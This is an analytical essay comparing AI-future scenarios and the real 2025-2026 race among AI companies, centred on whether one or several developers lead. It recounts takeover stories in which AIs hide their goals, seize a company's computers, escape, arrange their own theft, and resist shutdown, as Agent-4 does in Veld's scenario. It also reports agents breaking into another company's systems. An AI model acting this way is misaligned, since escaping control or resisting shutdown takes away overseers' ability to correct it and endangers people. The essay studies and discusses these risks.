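| Plateau | Slows for lack of good training data | Many, including makers of small open models | Investors stop paying for ever larger models |
| Big AI | Steady, with AI helping engineers | Five American companies | High costs, dependent customers, limits on open models |
| Diplomacy | Fast until an AI escapes its developer's control | A few American and Chinese companies | Agreements between governments |
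| Arms race | Fast and increasingly secret | One American and one Chinese project | Each government fears the other |
| Take-off | Very fast, as AIs take over research | One American and one Chinese company, later more | Companies release strong models |

Big AI describes how the AI industry could consolidate without a runaway leader or a government-ordered merger. Three American companies are level and two are close behind, and their secrets spread as researchers change jobs. Newcomers still can't compete, because the five own the data centers and the software that people use every day, and switching is expensive. The US government then restricts the release of open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which removes a cheap alternative. In one ending, a European company breaks into the market anyway. In the other, the five quietly divide the world market among themselves,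 and American firms threaten to leave Europe if it regulates them. China is more than a year behind, and there is no race between states.

Arms race is the scenario closest to AI 2027. Both include the theft of an American model in 2027 and a secret shared by 200 people. But in Arms race, the president refuses the leading company's request for an exclusive partnership and brings in all three top companies, because he thinks they will move faster by combining their knowledge. This is closer to the joint venture Aschenbrenner expected than to AI 2027's early bet on one company. The scenario ends either in a war over Taiwan or in a standoff that leaves three blocs, with Europe as the third.

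Take-off is the more useful comparison, because research speeds up as it does in AI 2027, but more companies still catch up. In 2027 AIs triple the pace of research at the leading American and Chinese companies, and these companies pull ahead of their domestic rivals. The American company then publishes the weights of a model that is five months out of date, partly to keep the world from depending on Chinese open models, and its Chinese competitor responds two days later with models of its own. The following year the president comes to fear the American company's hidden abilities and persuades it to sell access to its best system. By the end of 2029 second-tier companies in both countries also have superintelligent AIs.

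These decisions are political guesses, no better supported than the rivals' failed appeal in AI 2027, but they show how much AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain's choice to hold Agent-2 back. They also give little reassurance about safety. In one ending, the AIs turn out to be misaligned in different ways, negotiate, and build a common successor, much as Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart do in AI 2027.

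### What counts as a clear leader

The Centre for Future Generations explained how it arrived at the five. Its team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Three of the nine concern the field directly:

- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Is the best American developer less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one?
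- Are the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations public?

AI 2027 has no clear front-runner by the first test, but OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent in August 2027 is worth almost three years of research at human speed. A threshold in calendar time works while progress is steady, but it misses the kind of lead AI 2027 describes. The Centre, however, cared about a full year because a large lead gives a developer time to work on alignment and makes it easier for governments to step in.

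The team also ruled out any arms race in which AI cannot yet make AI research at least three times faster, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as so urgent. That judgment alone removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, and it is open to question. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI in November 2024, when AI was far from tripling the speed of research. But its recommendation to Congress falls well short of the Centre's definition of an arms race, which requires both governments to have launched projects worth more than $10 billion, nationalized companies or formed far-reaching partnerships with them, in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage.

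The Centre decided against giving each scenario a probability. Its scenarios are not independent evidence about AI 2027, because Kokotajlo and Lifland advised on them and the team drew on a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Davidson also advised, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who soon became one of the best-known critics of the race story.

### Stories with one company

Two widely read takeover stories of 2025 have a single company at the center. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows an AI called U3, which its developer trains through repeated self-improvement. U3 automates the company's research and secretly acquires goals of its own. Some people worry that they can no longer read its thoughts, but their worries go mostly unheeded because competition with other companies and countries is so intense. U3 then takes covert control of the company's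 computers. Later it provokes a war between the United States and China to distract people while it prepares biological weapons.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the story was not a prediction. He didn't expect progress to be so fast, and meant the story as a sample from the worst futures he found plausible. The plot depends on rivals putting pressure on U3's developer, but they don't have to be weak, few or Chinese. If the developer had four equal competitors, most of the plot could stay the same, though the other companies' AIs would have to be too weak to interfere or willing to join in. If it had no competitors, it would lose its reason for ignoring the warnings.

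In the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story in which a company called Galvanic runs a new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on unsolved mathematical problems. Sable works out how to hide its intentions, escapes, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually spreads a disease that makes people depend on AI for treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would go this way. They compare the situation to playing against a much stronger chess program, where you can be sure you will lose but can't predict the moves.

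The book uses a single company mainly to keep the story short, because its thesis is that any group that builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction, whether the group is American or Chinese and however far ahead it is. Merging the American projects would only help if the merged project then stopped, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. The story does assume, though, that Sable becomes dangerous within a night, before anyone else has a comparable AI. This is the fast, local jump that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008. If the takeoff lasted a year, Sable would probably have to deal with other companies' AIs as well as with people.

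AI 2027 fails the same test, because without DeepCent there would be no theft, no fear of losing the lead, and no reason for the committee to split 6–4 over a dangerous AI. The two projects are part of its causal argument, so evidence about whether China is racing bears on AI 2027 much more than on the stories by Clymer or by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The doubt that China was racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned that evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning at greater length. It says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the race story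 appear almost exclusively in the West and in important respects don't match how people in China talk about AI or develop it. It adds that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* holds that no race to AGI was under way in mid-2025, although the rhetoric had moved toward one. It notes that Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted a race without endorsing it.

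The argument has two parts that need different evidence. One concerns who tells the story of a race and why. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in, describes how technology companies invoked China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told its author it was an open secret in Washington that attaching "China" to a proposal gets it done. The article grants that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. People who profit from a claim can also be right, so this evidence doesn't show what China was doing.

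The other part is about China itself, and the evidence is mostly an absence of signs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret program would look the same from outside, at least until it needed very large data centers. There are also signs that Beijing considers AI strategically important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a Reuters report that China told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States. But a government could take both steps because it wants better factories and public services, so neither shows that China is trying to win a race to AGI.

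This makes the criticism stronger against people who said a race had already begun than against AI 2027, in which China also starts out uninterested in such a race and its leader changes his mind only in mid-2026. Evidence from 2025 that Beijing preferred practical applications is consistent with that opening. The dispute is over what would change Beijing's mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same concern as Aschenbrenner's critics, that the race story itself could do so. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted the United States to respond more aggressively, and Chinese officials might reason the same way.

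American policy did not consistently fit the idea of a race with China either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account of private conversations in which President Biden's senior officials said that every move was meant to keep China from winning at AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the later decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington was not always acting like a government in a race. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the future would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

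If Ó hÉigeartaigh was right, there were as many serious projects as leading American companies, all under one government. Washington could then slow the race by regulating them, without first reaching an agreement with Beijing. Vance was unsure he had that option.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned whether winning would bring dominance even if there was a race. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they meant that AI would change the world over decades, through institutions that people control, and would not suddenly become an independent actor. They did not mean that AI was unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

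They separated several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations then adopt those products and reorganize their work around them. Adoption and reorganization are slow even when invention is fast. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to change their buildings' layout and how they organized labor. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or driving, developers also have to learn from real-world experience, which they can't safely hurry.

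A lead of a few months means little on this view. Suppose two countries adopt a technology along the same S-shaped curve, but one starts six months later. If adoption takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the gap between them never exceeds about 3 percentage points, but if it takes two years, the gap reaches 27 points. A follower could also win by adopting faster. If it needed 15 years instead of 20, it would reach 90 percent four and a half years before the leader. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the related criticism that Washington's strategy may focus too much on a single dimension of competition and on the idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive advantage.

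Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI gets power only if people give it access to money, machines and authority, which they can withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would greatly outperform trained people, especially people using AI, at tasks such as persuasion or forecasting world events. OpenBrain's influence in 2028 depends on such abilities.

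AI 2027's takeoff, however, needs very little adoption, because OpenBrain uses its AIs for its own research and needs nobody else's permission. Even if hospitals and factories took 40 years to reorganize, the takeoff would not be delayed. Narayanan and Kapoor had a partial answer. They observed that the number of machine learning papers had doubled about every two years without a clear matching rise in progress, because researchers crowd around the same popular ideas. More research, even from AIs, might therefore yield less than the multipliers suggest. This is weaker evidence for a lower multiplier than the history of electric motors, because an AI company can reorganize its own laboratory far faster than a country can rebuild its factories.

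The essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, as a subject that needs separate analysis. Aschenbrenner's case for racing is mainly military, and armies facing a threatening rival have sometimes adopted weapons much faster than firms adopt machinery. So the essay gives good reasons to doubt that a lead would quickly become economic dominance, but it offers much less on the military dominance that worried him.

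Narayanan and Kapoor opposed policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. Much like Buterin, they preferred to make society more resilient to misuse, with many people able to use AI for defense.

### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Both sides could sign it because they agreed, in its first two points, that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that if AGI were developed and deployed in the near future it would not be normal. They also thought that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks, and that AGI might not arrive in that decade. They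 all expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

Several of the shared recommendations conflict with the secretive single project of AI 2027. The signatories regarded alignment as unsolved and opposed letting AIs make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency and outside audits, wanted governments to be able to follow what companies were doing, and thought that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be bad and that governments should watch for it. The AI 2027 team saw this as the central danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the recommendation while thinking such an event unlikely, since watching for it requires little effort.

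The two sides still disagreed about how soon AGI would come and how suddenly its effects would follow. The AI 2027 team thought it could well arrive within a few years, and that AIs doing research inside one company could then change the world before most organizations had learned to use the previous generation of AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the slow steps between an invention and its use to keep limiting the pace of change, which would give rival companies, regulators and other countries years to respond to any leader. The statement included no test that would settle this. The most direct test would be to measure how much faster research goes inside the leading companies as AIs take over more of it, and whether the company with the best AIs increases its lead over the rest.

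## The authors' own scenarios with several companies, 2026

By 2026 the AI 2027 team had accepted one of their critics' main objections and thought it more likely that several American companies would stay close together. That year they published a scenario with three such companies, a plan for keeping many companies level, and proposals for slowing all of them at once.

### Why AI 2027 had one leader

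In his August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said the scenario has a single leader mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, when he wrote the first draft. He added that the team could probably have foreseen the closer race that followed. OpenAI had led mostly because it started using far more compute before anyone else, and rivals can erase that kind of head start by buying chips. Anyone who guessed that compute would be spread among several companies should therefore have expected a close race.

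The team had made that guess. Dean's compute forecast had two or three companies of similar size, and Lifland told AXRP that much of the work on it dated from early in the project.

Lifland thought that if there were two or three strong companies instead of one, they would release their models sooner. They would also be racing each other as well as China, and because they don't trust each other much, the race could become more reckless. But different companies would decide what values their AIs have, and each could act as a check on the others, so he considered three companies much better than one for avoiding a concentration of power. He also expected the AIs' goals to vary more, perhaps with some AIs aligned and others not.

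He made an exception for government favor. If officials use one company's AIs all the time and do what its chief executive wants, he said, that company can "probably just crush their competitors", even if its AIs are hardly better than theirs. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that three tied companies might each influence a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure, but he suspected that the government would mostly trust one company. Filan then suggested that each company might instead have a one-third chance of being the favorite. Power would stay divided in the first case, but in the second a single company would end up with all of it, even if the research race had been close.

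### Three American companies in January 2027

Steven Veld had already written a scenario about a close race, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published that January. He wrote it in a training program for AI safety researchers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped decide what happens in it. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but changes two main assumptions. First, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only one month behind at the start of 2027. Second, OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, fights back when people want to shut it down. Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

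DeepCent starts more than six months behind and catches up by stealing Agent-2, much as in AI 2027. The American companies behave differently than in AI 2027. Some executives would rather use their chips for research than for customers, but others win the argument by saying that without revenue and investment they can't keep building data centers. One of Mowshowitz's readers had complained that AI 2027 left out this pressure. By early summer the companies are selling agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. Unemployment jumps, and a flaw in hospital software rewritten by NeuroMorph's model kills four patients. Congress then makes the companies hand over their best models' weights for national security tests.

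OpenBrain's lead still grows. Elaris has more compute, but its models reason in human-readable text, which is less efficient. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 25 in August to 50 in September, so even a rival that stayed one month behind would by then be missing about 36 months of research at human speed. Over the summer, the chief executives of NeuroMorph and Elaris start talking privately about combining their resources to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain does.

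Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, after a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 percent of the combined company, which keeps a single flagship model, Elara-3. The president has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other's alignment, and then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

In early November, American intelligence discovers that China has overtaken the United States. Agent-4 had let Chinese hackers steal it, and it then helped to improve DeepCent's model. The president decides to pool the country's compute under the Defense Production Act by having one company absorb the other. He chooses Elaris to absorb OpenBrain, which has led the race all year, because Elaris's AI looks more trustworthy, and he sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute.

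| Date in Veld's scenario | Leading projects | What changes the number |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2027 | Three American, one Chinese | DeepCent stays in the race by stealing Agent-2 |
| Early October 2027 | Two American, one Chinese | Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph to catch OpenBrain |
| Early November 2027 | One American, one Chinese | The president sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris |
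| Late November 2027 | One American, one Chinese, while over a dozen other governments use Agent-4 | Agent-4 publishes its own weights |
| End of 2028 | One AI, Consensus-1, runs on most of the world's AI chips | The leading AIs make a deal |

After Agent-4 leaks, many more governments have a strong AI, and Russia, India and Brazil are among those that use it. The leak does not add any leading projects, because these countries know that the United States has far more compute and will soon leave them behind. Washington also forms a coalition, which has no equivalent in AI 2027. The United States offers 15 percent of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors into their data centers, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris.

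In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the Americans continue. The United States has narrowly regained the lead, but it chooses to negotiate. Elara-3, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model agree to divide outer space among themselves. The Chinese model gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both this secret bargain and a public arms control treaty. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three-quarters of space.

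### What still narrows the field

Having no single leader removes only one of the causes of consolidation in AI 2027. Espionage still keeps China in second place, fear of China still leads a president to merge companies, and pooled chips still help the merged project recover the lead. OpenBrain's faster research frightens two competitors into merging but never makes them irrelevant, and OpenBrain ends up losing.

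It is hard to tell how much of this follows from the close race, because Veld also added a second theft, in which Agent-4 arranges to have itself stolen. The president pools compute because China has moved ahead, and the theft is largely why it has. With three companies close together, shutting down one company's model should set a country back relatively little, since the others have something almost as good. That ought to make an emergency merger less necessary than in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has no strong domestic rival. In Veld's story, Elara-3 does stay in use after Agent-4 is gone. Without the second theft, Washington might have had no reason to interfere with OpenBrain's chips.

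The private merger depends less on Agent-4's tactics, but it goes remarkably smoothly. Two of the country's three leading AI companies combine during a national scandal, and no antitrust agency or court appears in the story. A reader of the post thought the next scenarios should name real companies, because much depends on who leads and who joins whom. If Google were ahead, for instance, Anthropic and xAI might merge while OpenAI stayed independent, or all three might combine.

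Another reader doubted that anyone in power would react at all. He cited polls in which voters ranked AI among the least important issues, thought the hospital deaths would make headlines for a day, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change politics as much as Veld describes. If he is right, the three companies would face much less pressure from the public and Congress and might stay separate for longer.

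Veld's story also suggests an answer to a worry from the 2025 exchange with Buterin, in which Kokotajlo expected safety work to delay a company by more than three months. In July and August 2027, NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, while Elaris uses 7 percent and OpenBrain 3. NeuroMorph and Elaris fall behind, but Elaris still wins because the president is choosing which company to trust. How much caution hurts a company therefore depends on who picks the winner. In a purely commercial race, the safety work might have ended Elaris's chances, and a president who cared only about capability might have picked OpenBrain.

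Veld was surprised that his scenario ended so much like AI 2027 after such a different middle. He had tried leaving out Consensus-1, then having it protect many nations' interests, but both versions ran into problems. He couldn't say whether the endings were similar because he lacked imagination or because of something real about the situation. The similarity is weak evidence for the second explanation, since he took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and worked with two of its authors. Kokotajlo found the sudden upheaval and the grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He took them seriously because the team's tabletop exercises often go that way, but he thought the United States might also have kept racing and won everything.

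On AXRP, Lifland gave a more general reason to expect some central authority even in a world with many AIs. A future technology might be so destructive, and so hard to defend against, that the world would need rules about what any AI may do. He thought that if the AIs are aligned, who controls them and sets those rules matters more than how many AIs there are. He was mostly imagining a fast takeoff, in which one actor or a small group gets a chance to decide the future and every later AI follows from that decision.

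Filan presented an argument for a lasting variety of AIs from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. AIs with different goals would trade with one another and want secure property. Each would expect better AIs to come along later, so none would want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete, and this would protect humans too. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, and that an AI that had reached them would have no successors to fear. Filan replied that reaching them might take a very long time, but conceded that Lifland's view makes more sense if everything happens at once.

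### Plan A: many companies under two governments

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) moved from prediction to advice with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think the United States and China should do. In their story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively. The plan delays it to 2040, partly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) put it, by spreading power across more companies and countries. One of its four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to let multiple companies in multiple countries reach comparable levels of capability.

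In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other existing companies keep training models there and selling them, but the models may not exceed a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. The companies must also publish their algorithms, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*.

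These rules interfere with almost everything that makes OpenBrain's lead grow in AI 2027. A company with better AIs would reach the ceiling first, then have to wait for the others to catch up. It would have to share its methods, so spies would have little to steal. Inspections would give each government less reason to fear a secret project in the other country. Plan A goes further than Davidson and Hadshar's proposal to make a leader sell its weaker models to rivals, because it limits how good the best model may be and makes companies share their methods.

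China agrees to the deal in the story partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie is an improvement. Keeping the tie takes more than equal AIs. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. If the two start level, then after ten years the American economy is

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

times as large and could easily crush its rival. The governments therefore confine growth driven by AI to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

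A single winner is still possible if somebody cheats. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that.

Plan A has many companies, but only two governments matter in it. Other countries join as observers with almost no votes. In return for following the rules, they get access to the AIs, some data centers and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten remarks that their participation isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Like AI 2027, Plan A assumes two dominant states, but in Plan A they make a deal instead of racing.

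The blogger 1a3orn objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the bargain contains no procedures for making decisions. One of the authors replied on LessWrong that they had debated how much structure to impose and settled on open research and mutually assured compute destruction, a mechanism meant to prevent a sudden takeoff if the deal collapses. Beyond that, nations would have to muddle through case by case. The objection matters for the number of powers because, when two governments must agree and there is no voting rule, only those two each have a veto in practice.

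A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies, wrote in *Total research transparency would be nice* that keeping the companies level would also require the government to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. The United States would have to give up much of its lead over China too. The writer expected a more limited arrangement, built on outside auditors. This would keep the safety checks but do much less to keep the companies level, because auditors can tell a government what a company is doing but don't help its rivals catch up.

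A reader of the launch post asked why the government never takes over the AI companies in the plan. He argued that the Defense Production Act provides the legal authority, and that once voters fear AI and dislike the companies' chief executives, the candidate with the most drastic solution has an advantage. He doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership, because politicians who believe in superintelligence won't leave it in private hands and those who don't believe in it have no reason to make a deal.

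This is the strongest political objection to keeping many companies, and it resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction of 2024. It probably overstates how much ownership matters, because a government that can inspect every large data center and limit every model already has much of the control that ownership would give it. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a frightened president uses a law to close five companies within weeks. Oddly, nobody in Washington tries to use that law in Plan A, although the fear is at least as great.

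Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues more broadly that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He cites the odds given by Plan A's own authors. Individually, they give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. These low odds don't refute the plan, because it is a recommendation, but they do mean that its authors still consider a world of many evenly matched companies unlikely.

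### Slowing every American company at once

*AI 2040* puts the agreement with China before any serious domestic regulation. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, considered the opposite order. They were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues tried to get the safety pause that Aschenbrenner expected from a single project without merging anyone, by putting every frontier company under the same rules. They offered four options:

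- The government could order a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
- It could require them to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for improving their models.
- It could forbid them to use a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended.
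- It could set a limit on the risk each company may create, with outside assessors to judge it.

The compute rule would slow the companies without making them more equal, because a company with twice its rival's chips would still have twice as many for research. The nine-month rule would do more to limit a runaway lead. Companies would probably release each model before they were allowed to use it for their own research, and rivals would have months to study it. The leader would still get better research AI first, but each turn of the feedback loop would take at least nine months, so its lead could not multiply within weeks.

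In the risk option, the number of companies directly affects how safe each one must be. Lifland and colleagues use an example in which a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could bring this down to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they say, each could run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. They don't show the calculation, but the figure fits a takeoff of about 17 months:

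1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40 percent.

To stay within the same total, a single company could run a risk of about 3 percent a month, while each of six companies could run only half a percent. This limit turns the urn argument against Davidson and Hadshar into a regulation. It treats the companies' risks as independent and doesn't count any protection one company's AI might give people from another's. The rules are meant to make the takeoff last longer, so the monthly limit might have to be lower still.

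Lifland and colleagues also tried to keep the government from choosing a winner, which Lifland had described to AXRP as a danger. A rule about shares of compute applies to every company equally, so officials can't easily use it to punish one they dislike. A company could still bribe them to look away, but that would be relatively easy to catch. Risk assessments are more open to abuse because they depend on judgment, and nobody can prove that an assessor was biased. In both AI 2027's slowdown ending and Veld's scenario, a takeover of compute under the Defense Production Act decides how the race ends. The post mentions such a takeover only as an example in a long list of other ways to slow AI down.

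China limits how long this could last. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a good deal by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave them with less to copy. A slowdown could even help the American lead if China can steal whatever American companies build. Racing to superhuman AI would then give it to both countries at nearly the same time, whereas companies that slowed down and improved their security might reach it with a larger lead.

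### Kokotajlo before the Senate

By September Kokotajlo was describing the race mainly as a contest between two American companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), his five-minute statement to a Senate subcommittee, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence by trying to automate AI research, and he gave them about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. The statement doesn't mention China. The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo warned that automated research would involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger.

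He asked the companies to be much more open and to use less of their compute for research. He cited estimates that both were using about half of their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 percent. This would leave them a fifth of their research compute, but under the takeoff forecast's assumption about how compute affects research speed, they would still work at about 53 percent of their previous pace. The cut would also leave the two companies in the same order, which removes one common reason to refuse it, the risk of falling behind the other.

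It would not remove the fear of falling behind China. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead. Lifland and colleagues had argued in August that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But the US government would have to notice the threat in time, and a Chinese company that kept its best model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, would look further behind than it was.

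## The real field beside the scenarios, April 2025 to December 2026

Kokotajlo named only Anthropic and OpenAI to the senators, but Google was close behind them or level. In the autumn of 2026, the lead shifted among the three companies every few weeks.

### Three American companies, weeks apart

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from about the same time, beat it 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led because of a record score in mathematics and was still three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 models then set several records before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum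 ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a coding test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5 and Gemini at 61.2. On a test of business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9 percent, followed by Fable 5.2 at 51.4 and Astra at 41.4.

Fable 5.2 was unrivaled for eight days, until OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparison, in which the new Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost per task. By the end of the month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's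 index only at its maximum effort setting, and that one setting lower the top models tie at 62.

The models the three companies sell are weeks apart, and perhaps two or three months apart on the tests where one company is strongest. Harms predicted this in April 2025, when he expected competitors to be less than two months behind at the start of 2027. AI 2027 assumed its leader would be three to nine months ahead from late 2025, which has turned out wrong for the American companies, as Lifland had more or less conceded by August. Anthropic arguably has a slim lead. On the index Sebastian Raschka used in December to date the progress of the best models, Anthropic's models were the first to reach each of the three levels he mentions for the second half of 2026. But a competitor can erase that lead with its next release, and the scenarios describe a more lasting one.

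A tie at this level may also be weak evidence about a takeoff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the capabilities index. In AI 2027, too, several American companies release comparable products until the end of 2026, and the gap becomes decisive only afterward.

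### Why points and months disagree

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In its November 2026 launch post for Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That twofold lead amounts to only about three months of progress, because the top score has doubled about every three months since the index appeared in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, a smaller model only weeks older than Fable 5.2, also scored about 21 percent.

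The index exaggerates differences between agents because a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 85.5 percent of the time finishes 21 percent of projects, while one at 91.5 percent finishes 41 percent, about twice as many. On a test that gives partial credit, the two agents would score almost the same.

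Measuring lags in days also has problems. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines the lag as the time since a proprietary model, one whose weights its developer keeps private, first matched the open-weight model's score. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 the same model was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed. The relevant lag for the scenarios is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two lags are equal only if the follower takes the same path as the leader and progresses as fast as the leader did. A follower moving half as fast would need about twice as long.

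The measured gap also depends on which release is counted as the start. AI 2027 counts a month between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and suggests that the true gap was wider. Raschka counts 130 days, starting from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. Outsiders would get a third figure if they knew when each developer first had its model working and measured from those dates.

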